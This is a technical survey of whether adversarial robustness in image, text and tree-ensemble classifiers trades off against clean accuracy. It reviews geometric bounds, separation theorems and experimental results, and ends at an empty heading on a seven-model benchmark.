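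Several other results assume that each class follows a Gaussian distribution. For example, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training lowers the clean accuracy of these simplified transformers even with unlimited data. However, the structure of the data can remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness. *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (Bahmani, 2025) describes a result by Javanmard and Mehrabi (2024) for inputs with many features that all derive from a few hidden variables. Under certain conditions, the most accurate classifier's boundary error shrinks to zero as the number of features grows.

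Bahmani's own theorem, first released in November 2024, covers regression as well as classification and assumes very little about the data. It requires only that the loss obey a loose version of the triangle inequality, which common losses do. For classification it gives

clean error + robust error ≥ share of inputs whose predicted label can change within the budget

It also gives a second lower limit for the same sum: the probability that two labels drawn independently for the same input differ. This probability reflects label noise, which no classifier can remove.

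In classification, the first limit follows from the definition of robust error. If a classifier gives two different labels to versions of an input within the perturbation budget, at least one label is wrong, so the input already counts towards robust error. Robustness must therefore reduce accuracy if every nearly optimal classifier has many unstable predictions. The theorem does not establish whether photographs meet this condition.

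In Bahmani's regression example, which has d uncorrelated features of equal variance and a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, a nearly optimal linear predictor can't withstand L∞ perturbations much larger than 1/√d. The budget of 0.06 in the 10,000-feature example follows the same pattern, since it equals 6/√d. This limit doesn't carry over directly to images, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated.

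*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) allows curved boundaries and many kinds of distribution. It assumes that the probability of each label changes smoothly across the input space, that not too many inputs have nearly even odds, and that data occur everywhere in the space. The paper proves that, for some attack sizes, no method can have the best possible guarantees for both clean error and robust error.

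Their proof extends the idea behind the stripes. Where the more probable label alternates within a small region, a classifier can either ignore the changes and lose some clean accuracy, or follow them and make every input within reach of the new boundary vulnerable. These guarantees are for the worst distribution that meets the assumptions, so the trade-off on a particular dataset may be much smaller.

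Morris and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion from similar assumptions. They suppose that the class densities are smooth enough near the Bayes-optimal boundary and that one class clearly becomes more probable as an input moves away from that boundary. If the classifier can take any shape, the boundary of the most robust classifier lies within a distance of order √ε from the Bayes-optimal boundary, or of order ε if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth. A small budget should therefore reduce clean accuracy only slightly, especially since the classes are almost equally probable near the boundary.

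The constant in "of order ε" can be large, however. For smooth boundaries, it grows in proportion to the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and multiplying that by the standard budget of 8/255 gives about 96, while each pixel value can only range from 0 to 1. The theorem is therefore useful for very small budgets but may not be for the standard one.

### The objection that the classes overlap

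Critics object that the best-known examples make robustness impossible by construction. In the stripes example, an allowed perturbation can change an input's true label. Similarly, in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a perturbation can give an input with label +1 the weak features of an input with label −1. A photograph of a dog, however, still shows a dog after each pixel has changed by 8/255. Yang and colleagues also found that images from different classes in standard datasets are too far apart for perturbations within the usual budgets to turn one into another.

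Distances between the examples in a dataset can't prove on their own that the underlying classes are separate. In the model with 10,000 weak features, any two inputs in a dataset of realistic size will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, which is fifty times the attacker's budget. The examples look well separated under L∞, but the theorem still holds.

Tsipras and colleagues anticipate the objection that people are both accurate and robust, so a classifier with both qualities must exist. They reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore fragile features that networks use. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may depend on fragile features for their accuracy, and robust training would stop them from using those features.

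This second reply is plausible, and the relabelling experiment supports it. But it explains only why robust training lowers the accuracy of today's networks, and does not show that every possible classifier must lose accuracy to become robust.

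## The view that accuracy and robustness rise together

This view rests on the intuition that a classifier should be hard to fool if it has learned its task well. That intuition needs evidence, because ordinary training produces CIFAR-10 networks with about 95% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy.

The best support for this view comes from geometry. In a space with many dimensions, even a small set of errors can lie close to most inputs. If rearranging the errors can't move them further away, a classifier can become more robust only by making fewer errors.

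### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first released as "Adversarial Spheres". The classifier has to tell which of two spheres a point is on. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and each input is a list of 500 numbers that marks a random point on one of them.

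They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD restricted to the sphere, so the true label could not change. PGD still found errors, at an average L2 distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

In 500 dimensions, the positions of the inner sphere's points along any one direction roughly follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√500, or 0.045, so about 97% of the points are within 0.1 of the "equator" at right angles to that direction. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong, and all its errors form a cap around one pole. To hold 1% of the surface, the cap has to start 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, or only 0.10. Most points are near the equator, so the average distance from a point to an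 error is about 0.10.

A cap is the best case. An older theorem proves that no other arrangement of the same amount of error is further from the points on average. For any classifier on this task, then, the limit is approximately

average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions. Even at an error rate of 1 in 10 million, the limit is only 0.23. Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 would mean cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

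Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. The measured distances were all close to the limit, so on this task the error rate almost determines the robustness. With unlimited training data, a simple network whose decision boundary is a stretched sphere learned to make no errors, so there were none for an attacker to find.

When trained on only a million examples, the same network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, but an attacker could still find points it misclassified. The network's decision boundary was stretched or squashed so much along 325 of its 500 axes that it crossed one of the two spheres. These faults cancel out for a random point, but an attacker can move the point towards a single faulty axis.

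### The Gaussian calculation

Random noise in many dimensions almost always has about the same length, so noisy copies of one photograph nearly lie on a sphere around the original, even though photographs themselves don't lie on a sphere. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to connect robustness with accuracy on noisy images.

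Take a correctly classified image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of its n values. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at an L2 distance d from the clean image. A noisy copy crosses the boundary only if the part of the noise that points straight at it is larger than d. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however large n is. The error rate under noise, μ, is therefore

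μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance d to the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. The noise vector has a length of about σ√n, which is 5.54 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. So the classifier is still correct under 99% of random changes of length 5.54, even though there is an error about 24 times closer. In three dimensions, the noise vector would be only about 0.17 long, which is less than the distance to the boundary.

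| Error rate under noise (σ = 0.1) | Distance from the clean image to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.01% | 0.37 |
| 0.0001% | 0.48 |

Cutting the error rate in this noise from 1% to 0.01% increases the distance to the boundary only from 0.23 to 0.37. The error rate would have to fall to about 3 in 10 million for the distance to reach 0.5, the usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10.

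Real decision boundaries are not flat, so this distance is an estimate. A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for any boundary, but it concerns the distance from the noisy copies instead of the clean image. It implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, which is 0.23 with the same figures.

Ford and colleagues checked both distances on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For most clean images, PGD found an error at roughly the distance expected if the boundary were flat. The distances from noisy images were close to the theorem's maximum. Adversarial training moved the errors further away and made the network more accurate on noisy images.

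This is good evidence that robustness and accuracy in noise are connected, but clean accuracy is a different quantity, and Ford and colleagues say their results are compatible with adversarial training lowering it. The connection between robustness and accuracy in noise doesn't always hold. Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network resists small perturbations but is no more accurate in noise than an ordinary one. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on other kinds of corruption. On CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, it cut accuracy from about 85% to 55%.

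### Adversarial training as data augmentation

A more practical argument compares adversarial training to data augmentation. Programmers often augment their data by adding altered copies of the training examples, such as flipped photographs, with the original labels. This can raise clean accuracy by teaching the model which changes to ignore. Adversarial training looks like an extreme version that uses the most confusing copy of each example, so one might expect it to raise clean accuracy too.

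Tsipras and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy depends on the amount of training data. With few examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added examples, and with enough data the adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones.

Their theory of fragile features may explain this. Many faint patterns in a small dataset match the labels only by coincidence, so a network does better without them. With a larger dataset, more of the patterns the network learns have a real connection to the labels.

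*Shapes are not enough* (2026) reports a similar gain with little data. The researchers shrank the training set, then added at most one adversarial copy of each remaining example. Performance on clean test data rose in every run, by about one percentage point on average.

Gains are also possible with plentiful data, but the best-known example changes the network as well as the training images. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) introduced AdvProp, which trains on clean and attacked images together. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals using their average and spread. These statistics differ between clean and attacked images, so AdvProp uses separate normalisation layers for the attacked images and discards those layers after training. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B8, a large network, from 84.8% to 85.5%. A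 successor, *Fast AdvProp* (2022), reduces the large amount of computation needed for training. AdvProp shows that training on attacked images can help a network classify clean ones, but the gain in clean accuracy is not itself evidence that the final network resists attacks.

More recent results are mixed:

- **Bird sounds.** *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that adversarial training improved two classifiers on unaltered validation recordings. The experimenters used the same recordings to choose the size of the perturbations, which may flatter the result a little.
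- **Sentence pairs.** *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) trained a language model on small edits that change how two sentences are related, for example from neutral to contradictory. Errors on that kind of edit fell from 25.8% to 18.8% on a new set of edited sentences. On the original test set, accuracy hardly moved: it went from 90.4% to 90.6% for one class and from 85.3% to 85.1% for another.
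- **Text generation.** *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM* (2026) reports strong results on unfamiliar kinds of text after training with perturbations. The program learns these perturbations and does not search for the most harmful ones, so this supports augmentation in general more than adversarial training.

Ordinary augmentation also has uneven effects. In *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025), RandAug raised clean accuracy from 90.25% to 95.77% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 69.48% to 68.85% on the much larger ImageNet. Across all the methods tested, clean accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated. Some methods raised both, some lowered both, and others raised either one while lowering the other.

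### How far real models are from the limit

The geometric argument gives an upper limit on how far away errors can be at a given error rate. A model already at that limit can become more robust only by making fewer errors. The networks on the sphere task were nearly at the limit, but networks that classify real images are not, so the argument leaves room for them to become more robust at the same error rate.

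On real data, the position of a classifier's errors can matter much more for robustness than their number, as Gilmer and colleagues showed on MNIST. They looked for a region that contains 1% of the images but is as far as possible from the rest, and found one at an average L2 distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Unlike points on a sphere, MNIST images are spread widely in a few directions and narrowly in most others. Errors at the far end of a wide direction are distant from most images. In a narrow direction, the researchers found a region that held only 0.01% of the images but was 0.084 away on average.

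This also explains how the limit can coexist with a trade-off. Ford and colleagues point out that a network far below the limit can become more robust while its clean accuracy falls.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a general way to estimate the limit for a dataset. Their program searches for a region that holds a chosen share of the images, such as 5%, and has as few other images as possible within the attacker's budget, ε. If a classifier's errors filled exactly that region, an attacker could reach an error only from images inside it or within ε of it. The program built its regions from boxes, but Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, found much better regions by using everything on one side of a flat surface.

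The table gives the share of images in each region, then the share within the L∞ budget of that region. For the trained networks, these shares are the error rates without and with an attack. The MNIST network is from Mądry and colleagues, and the CIFAR-10 network is the 2024 network at the top of RobustBench.

| Dataset and budget | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Prescott and colleagues | Trained robust network |
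|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% | 1.20% → 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% | 6.32% → 26.29% |

The better search shows that the MNIST network was not close to the limit, contrary to what Mahloujifar and colleagues had concluded. On CIFAR-10, the attack adds about one percentage point of error for the best region but 20 points for the 2024 network. The spread of the images therefore can't explain most of that network's boundary error.

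These regions prove only that a robust arrangement of errors exists. Nobody knows how to train a classifier to make exactly those errors, and no good classifier would make them. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, show that when two classes form two Gaussian clouds, the most robust error region is far from the boundary between them, among the inputs that are easiest to classify. Real classifiers mostly fail on ambiguous inputs instead.

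They therefore repeated the search on CIFAR-10 but required the region to contain images whose labels people disagreed about roughly as much as those of images that robust networks get wrong. For a classifier with at least 8% clean error, the estimated ceiling on robust accuracy fell from 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time scored 66%, and the 2024 network scores 73.71%. A better search could find a more robust region, just as searching with half-spaces improved on searching with boxes, so 82% is not a proven maximum.

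### Limits that apply even to perfect classifiers

These limits all assume that the classifier makes some errors. Other theorems cover perfect classifiers by counting any change of label as a success for the attacker. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues that if each class is spread thinly enough over the space of all possible images, nearly every image has a successful perturbation, whatever the classifier. If this were true of photographs, better accuracy could not bring robustness. But *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a very small part of the space, and this does not establish whether photographs meet that condition.

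Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that image classes appear to be tightly packed. They estimated the volume of a box around each class in three image datasets, and the volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of values per image grew. With volumes this small, Shafahi and colleagues' formula gives a probability below zero, so it predicts nothing. The volumes are rough estimates, because the method needs more images than the datasets contain and the researchers had to add tens of thousands of altered copies. Tight packing also doesn't guarantee robustness, since the classes have to be far enough apart.

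Even so, the same researchers found that higher resolution made networks easier to fool. They trained and attacked models on the same pictures at widths from 64 to 400 pixels. For one model that classified vegetable seeds, the mean squared change per value needed to fool it on 90% of images fell tenfold, from 1.74 to 0.17 millionths. This result depends on how distance is measured, though. The larger images have 39 times as many values, so the total L2 distance needed to fool the model doubled, from about 0.15 to 0.29.

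## The view that accuracy and robustness are separate properties

Clean accuracy depends only on how a classifier labels inputs that occur in the data. Robust accuracy also depends on how it labels altered inputs, many of which never occur in the data. If there is empty space between the classes, the labels a classifier gives there don't affect its clean accuracy, but they can determine whether an attack succeeds.

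On this view, accuracy does not in general increase or reduce robustness. A perfectly accurate classifier can be fragile or robust, depending on how its training method makes it classify inputs from regions that contain no data.

### A histogram with an empty cell

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri give an example in which each input is a single number. Positive inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.25, and negative inputs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, with no inputs in between. Suppose the two classes are equally common.

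A histogram classifier divides the line into cells:

1. Start with one cell that runs from 0 to 1.
2. Split every cell that holds more than a set number of training examples into two equal halves.
3. Repeat until no cell holds more than that number.
4. Give each cell the majority label of its training examples. Label an empty cell "negative".

With enough training examples, the program splits the line at 0.5 and then at 0.25. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 is empty, so the program never splits it again and gives it the default label. Each of the other cells contains only one class, so clean accuracy is 100%.

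An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can push any positive-class input above 0.15 into the gap, where the histogram classifies it as negative. These inputs make up 40% of the positive class and 20% of all inputs, so robust accuracy is 80%. More training data doesn't help, because no example falls in the gap.

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. As the training set grows, its boundary approaches 0.375, the middle of the gap between the classes. Every input is then about 0.125 or more from the boundary, so an attack that can move an input by at most 0.1 always fails.

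| Label given to the gap | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All negative (the histogram) | 100% | 80% |
| All positive | 100% | 90% |
| Positive below 0.375, negative above (nearest neighbour) | 100% | 100% |

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also tested both methods on Half Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, with an L∞ budget of 0.1. As the training set grew, the nearest-neighbour classifier's robust accuracy approached 100%, while the histogram's approached 50%. They think the histogram did badly because its cells shrink as data accumulate, which leaves more empty cells close to the positive crescent.

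### What separates the two methods

Both methods classify an input by a weighted vote of the training labels. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives all the weight to one example, and the histogram shares it equally among the examples in the input's cell. For such a method to approach the best possible clean accuracy on well-separated classes, distant examples have to lose their weight as the training set grows:

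E[ weight at X of examples farther than a from X ] → 0

Here X is a random input from the data and a is any positive distance. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that a stronger condition is enough for robustness. Distant examples must also lose their weight at every point x′ that an attacker could reach from X:

E[ max over x′ within a of X of (weight at x′ of examples farther than b from x′) ] → 0, for every b > a

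Nearest neighbours meet this condition because, as the training set grows, more and more examples fall very close to X, so any x′ within a of X has many examples within b. In an empty cell, by contrast, the histogram has no examples to weight and returns its default.

If the classes overlap or nearly touch, adversarial pruning can remove the fewest training examples needed to leave different classes more than 2r apart before training, where r is the attacker's budget. On a noisy version of Half Moons with a budget of 0.09, robust accuracy after pruning approached 80% for nearest neighbours and 70% for the histogram.

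A single perturbation budget for all inputs can be too large for inputs near another class and needlessly small for the rest. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, propose a target classifier that doesn't depend on a fixed budget. The Bayes-optimal classifier is undefined where there are no data, so they extend it by giving each point outside the data the label of the nearest point inside. The extended classifier loses no clean accuracy, and no equally accurate classifier has larger safe regions around every input.

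Nearest-neighbour classifiers approach this target only if the number of neighbours that vote, k, grows faster than the logarithm of the number of training examples. Clean accuracy doesn't require k to grow as fast, because the votes only have to be right on average. Suppose 90% of the labels in some region are positive. A vote of three neighbours comes out negative 2.8% of the time, which hardly affects accuracy. But if the region contains 1,000 separate groups of three, about 28 of them vote negative, and an attacker only has to reach one. If each group has 15 neighbours instead, the chance that any of the 1,000 groups votes negative is only about 3%.

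### The separation theorem

Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart. Their proof uses local Lipschitzness, which limits how fast a score can change near an input. A score f is L-locally Lipschitz at radius r around x if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · dist(x, x′) for every x′ within r of x

Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, define the score fᵢ(x) as the distance from x to the closest possible input of class i, divided by r. The classifier picks the class with the lowest score.

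- An unaltered input of class y is at distance 0 from its own class, so its score for y is 0. Every other class is at least 2r away, so every other score is at least 2. The classifier is therefore right on every unaltered input.
- If an attacker moves the input by a distance d, its distance to any class changes by at most d, by the triangle inequality. Each score therefore changes by at most d/r, which makes it 1/r-locally Lipschitz.
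- If d is less than r, the score for the true class stays below 1 and every other score stays above 1. The label doesn't change.

In the histogram example, the classes are 0.25 apart, so r is 0.125. An input of 0.20 has scores of 0 for positive and 0.30/0.125 = 2.4 for negative. If an attacker moves it to 0.30, in the gap between the classes, the scores become 0.4 and 1.6, and the classifier still labels it positive.

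Yang and colleagues include perturbations of exactly r, which slightly overstates how much robustness is possible. If two classes are exactly 2r apart, a point midway between their closest inputs is exactly r from each, and no classifier can give it both labels.

The theorem is compatible with the weak-feature model, where the classes overlap. It applies to photographs only if their classes are far enough apart. It also assumes that the classifier is built using every possible input of each class, so it doesn't show that a training program can find such a classifier from examples.

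Yang and colleagues also estimated how fast the outputs of trained networks change with the input. For each test image, they searched within the budget for the altered image with the largest change in output per unit of L∞ distance, then averaged the results. The table gives figures for one small MNIST network at a budget of 0.1, with robust accuracy measured against a 10-step PGD attack. Gradient regularisation penalises steep changes in the loss.

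| Training method | Estimated Lipschitz constant | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.3 | 99.20% | 59.83% |
| Gradient regularisation | 26.1 | 99.29% | 91.03% |
| Adversarial training | 8.8 | 99.31% | 97.21% |
| TRADES with a high weight on stability | 2.9 | 97.54% | 93.68% |

The first three networks are almost equally accurate but differ greatly in robustness, as we would expect if the two properties were separate. The TRADES network is the smoothest but not the most robust, partly because it makes more mistakes on unaltered images. The pattern is less favourable on the harder images of CIFAR-10, where adversarial training cut the constant from 426 to 26 but also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 93.8% to 83.5%.

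### Models that are too simple

Nakkiran (2019) argues in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* that accuracy and robustness may trade off in practice because a robust classifier exists but is too complex for the type of model in use. In one of the paper's examples, the label is +1 or −1, and each feature equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49.

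With 10,000 features, a linear classifier can add them all up and return the sign of the total. The total averages 200 in the right direction with a standard deviation of 100, so the classifier is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can shift the total by 5,000, which is more than enough to reverse it. But if the classifier first rounds each feature to +1 or −1, whichever is closer, the attack has no effect. (The rounding defence that only hides its gradients is different, because an image's pixels can start close to a rounding threshold. Here every feature starts a full unit away from it.)

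| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Sum of 3 features | 51.5% | 13.3% |
| Sum of 10,000 features | 97.7% | about 0% |
| Sum of 10,000 rounded features | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Among the unrounded sums, those with more features have higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy. A researcher who tried only unrounded sums would see a trade-off, although the data don't require one.

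Robustness can require far more complexity than simple rounding. In Nakkiran's other example, most of the input is a string of zeros and ones that encodes a very hard puzzle, and the label is the puzzle's answer. One extra value contains a faint copy of the answer. An ordinary classifier can be right every time by reading the copy, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to solve the puzzle, which takes exponential time. Inputs with different labels always differ by 1 in at least one position in the string, so the separation theorem guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but it would take too long to run on a long string.

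In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for classes that a flat surface separates perfectly. They place inputs on a grid and move each input's last value slightly above or below 0.5, depending on its label. A linear classifier that reads only this value is always right. If an attacker erases the difference, a classifier has to work out the label from the input's position on the grid. With ten values per input and classes 0.2 apart, the grid has 5⁹ positions, or nearly 2 million, and the labels can follow any pattern.

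For the hardest patterns, the network has to grow exponentially with the number of input values. A much smaller network can still be robust on a finite training set, so high robust accuracy in training may not carry over to new inputs. Li and colleagues conjecture that this explains the low robust accuracy of real networks on test data. That's possible, but the labels of photographs are presumably much more orderly than those of the worst grid.

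Training can also fail to find a robust network even when the model is large enough to represent one. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies data in d dimensions that form well-separated clusters, with distances between clusters of order √d. It proves that gradient descent with infinitely small steps, if it fits the training data well enough, leads to a two-layer network that classifies new inputs accurately but can be fooled by perturbations much smaller than √d. Another network of the same kind resists perturbations of order √d. The result doesn't depend on the network's width, so the fragility is not caused by the network being too simple.

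Better algorithms may not always find a robust classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes problems in which the data are enough to identify a robust classifier, but no efficient algorithm that relies only on averages over the data can find it.

### Perturbations that leave the data

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, argue that accuracy is closely related to robustness against perturbations that produce inputs that could have occurred in the data, such as a slightly rotated letter. They argue that it is mostly independent of robustness against perturbations that produce inputs that never occur, such as a letter with faint specks on a background that is always black.

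They tested this on artificial images of the letters A to J, made from 1,000 fonts by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating each letter. Because they had built the images, they could attack the classifier by changing these settings instead of the pixels, which kept the attacked images within the data distribution. They also ran PGD on the pixels, with an L∞ budget of 0.3. For almost every successful PGD attack, the closest image that the settings could produce was the original, so the attack had moved the image almost perpendicularly away from the set of such images.

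Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. More training images lowered both the clean error and the success rate of attacks within the data. This makes sense because an image that fools the network and could have occurred in the test set is an ordinary mistake. But the success rate of pixel attacks barely changed as clean error fell, except in adversarially trained networks.

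A budget of 0.3 is large, so a floor effect could have hidden some differences between the networks. However, Stutz and colleagues also measured the average size of a successful perturbation on photographs of faces. This measure doesn't have that problem, and they reached the same conclusion with it. Their attack success rates count only images that the network labels correctly, so if the success rate stays constant, robust accuracy still rises in proportion to clean accuracy.

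Their distinction also helps explain the sphere experiment, where accuracy almost determined robustness. PGD searched only points on the sphere, all of which could have been test inputs, so every successful attack found an ordinary classification error.

Networks are often fragile outside the data because ordinary training barely constrains their behaviour there. If a corner pixel is black (value 0) in every training image, gradient descent without weight decay never changes the first-layer weights attached to it. They keep their random starting values, which have no effect until an attacker brightens the pixel. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that when the data lie in a linear subspace, a trained network's output can change steeply in directions perpendicular to it. The guaranteed steepness grows with the share of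 directions that the data leave unused.

Adversarial training adds examples in these unused directions. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) points out that the attacked inputs fill a region with as many dimensions as the whole input space. The network therefore has more to learn. In Stutz and colleagues' experiments on letters, adversarial training needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the clean accuracy of ordinary training.

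### When there is no gap between the classes

The separation theorem assumes a gap between the classes, but the bounds by Morris and colleagues do not. They show that if the classifier can take any shape, requiring robustness moves the Bayes-optimal boundary by at most order √ε, or order ε if that boundary is smooth.

They start with a robust classifier whose positive region extends a distance D past the Bayes-optimal boundary, and relabel a ball inside the extra region as negative. Negative inputs outnumber positive ones there by an amount proportional to D, so the change corrects more labels than it makes wrong. But the ball's surface is a new boundary where attacks can succeed. Per unit of the ball's volume, the gain in accuracy is proportional to D, and the loss in robustness is proportional to ε divided by the ball's radius.

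If the Bayes-optimal boundary has corners, the ball may have to be small enough to fit in the space beside the boundary, so its radius is proportional to D. The cut improves the classifier if D is larger than a multiple of ε/D, or equivalently a multiple of √ε. The most robust classifier can't be improved, so its D can't exceed that multiple of √ε. If the boundary is smooth, the ball can have a fixed size, and the limit on D becomes a multiple of ε.

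These bounds measure how far the boundary moves rather than how many more mistakes the classifier makes. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an input x is positive with probability x. The Bayes-optimal boundary is at 0.5, and moving it by s adds s² to the clean error, so a shift of 0.1 raises the error by one percentage point. If more inputs were close to 0.5, the same shift would raise the error by more.

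The main version of the theorem also assumes that the classifier is chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution. For a classifier fitted to a finite training set, Morris and colleagues need roughly

n ≥ ε^(−Cd)

training examples, where d is the number of input values and C is a constant between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, and 1/ε at the budget of 8/255 is about 31.9. Even with C at 1.5, and ignoring other constants, the formula gives 31.9 to the power of 4,608, or about 10⁶⁹²⁸ images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With only 20 input values, the same calculation still gives about 10⁴⁵ examples.

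The number of training examples is so large because the proof needs examples close to every point in the input space and assumes that both labels are possible everywhere. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images, so a robust classifier for them may need far fewer examples, but this theorem can't show how many.

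## Tree ensembles that are accurate and easily fooled

Tree ensembles are a good place to test whether accuracy brings robustness. They are often among the most accurate models for tabular data. Chen and colleagues point out that 17 of the 29 winning contest solutions that the website Kaggle published in 2015 used the boosted-tree program XGBoost. An exact solver can also find the smallest change to an input that makes a tree ensemble misclassify it, so researchers don't have to rely on an attack that may be too weak and overstate the ensemble's robustness.

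Trees are easy to fool, even though their scores change in jumps and leave an attacker no gradient to follow. Much of this vulnerability comes from the way ordinary training chooses splits.

### How a tree chooses its splits

To grow a tree, a program starts with all the training examples in one group. For each feature, it tries a threshold midway between each pair of neighbouring values. It scores every candidate split, keeps the best one, and repeats the process on the two groups that result. A common score is information gain:

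gain = H(labels before the split) − H(labels after the split)

H is the entropy. With two classes, it is 1 when they are equally common in a group and 0 when the group contains only one of them. The entropy after the split is the average for the two new groups, weighted by size. XGBoost uses a different score, based on derivatives of the loss. Both scores depend on which examples fall on each side of the threshold, but not on how close they are to it.

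Suppose two features each separate the classes perfectly, with a gap of 0.6 on one and 0.01 on the other. Both splits have the highest possible gain, so the program may pick either. If it splits at the narrow gap, some examples are only 0.005 from the threshold.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten points and two possible splits:

| Split | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
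| On the second feature | 80% | 0% |
| On the first feature | 70% | 70% |

An attacker can push any of the ten points across the threshold on the second feature, but no point is that close to the threshold on the first. Ordinary training still selects the split on the second feature because its gain is higher. For example, if each class has five points and this 80% split leaves one point on the wrong side in each group, its gain is 0.28. A 70% split on the first feature has a gain of 0.12 if one group has four points from one class and two from the other, and the remaining group has one and three. Methods for hardening trees instead score a split after the worst allowed perturbation, which would reduce the gain of the split on the second feature to zero.

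Most features don't separate the classes on their own, so the training algorithm usually has to place thresholds among closely spaced values. More training data brings those values closer together. Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) explain in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* that a threshold near the root can do particular damage, because an input that crosses it enters a different subtree with its own tests and predictions.

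### How thresholds add up

Averaging over the trees in an ensemble can leave their weaknesses in place, because the trees learn from the same data and often split on the same informative features. One small change to an input can therefore cross thresholds in many trees at once.

Suppose 100 trees each vote +1 or −1, and an input gets 70 positive votes and 30 negative ones, for a score of +40. If lowering one feature by 0.03 switches 25 of the positive votes to negative, the score falls by 50, to −10. Under L∞, the attacker can also change every other feature by 0.03 without increasing the size of the perturbation.

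Large ensembles offer many such opportunities. A tree of depth 4 has up to 15 splits, so 1,000 such trees have up to 15,000, or an average of up to about 19 per pixel on images with 784 pixels.

Attacks also repeatedly change the same few features. When Cascioli and colleagues restricted the attacker to about 19% of the features on average, the search wrongly reported only 6.4% of inputs as having no attack. They used large perturbation budgets, from 0.04 to 0.3 depending on the dataset and model. They suggest that some parts of an ensemble are disproportionately sensitive, and connect this to the fragile features Ilyas and colleagues described.

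It's less clear that adding trees makes a model more fragile overall. On diabetes records, Chen and colleagues' boosted ensemble of 20 trees was more accurate than a single tree (77.3% against 74.7%) but had a smaller mean L∞ evading distance (0.047 against 0.060). On breast cancer records, an ensemble of four trees had both higher accuracy than a single tree (96.4% against 94.2%) and a larger distance (0.201 against 0.173). These datasets are small, and the single trees and ensembles used different splitting scores.

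### The seven-model benchmark

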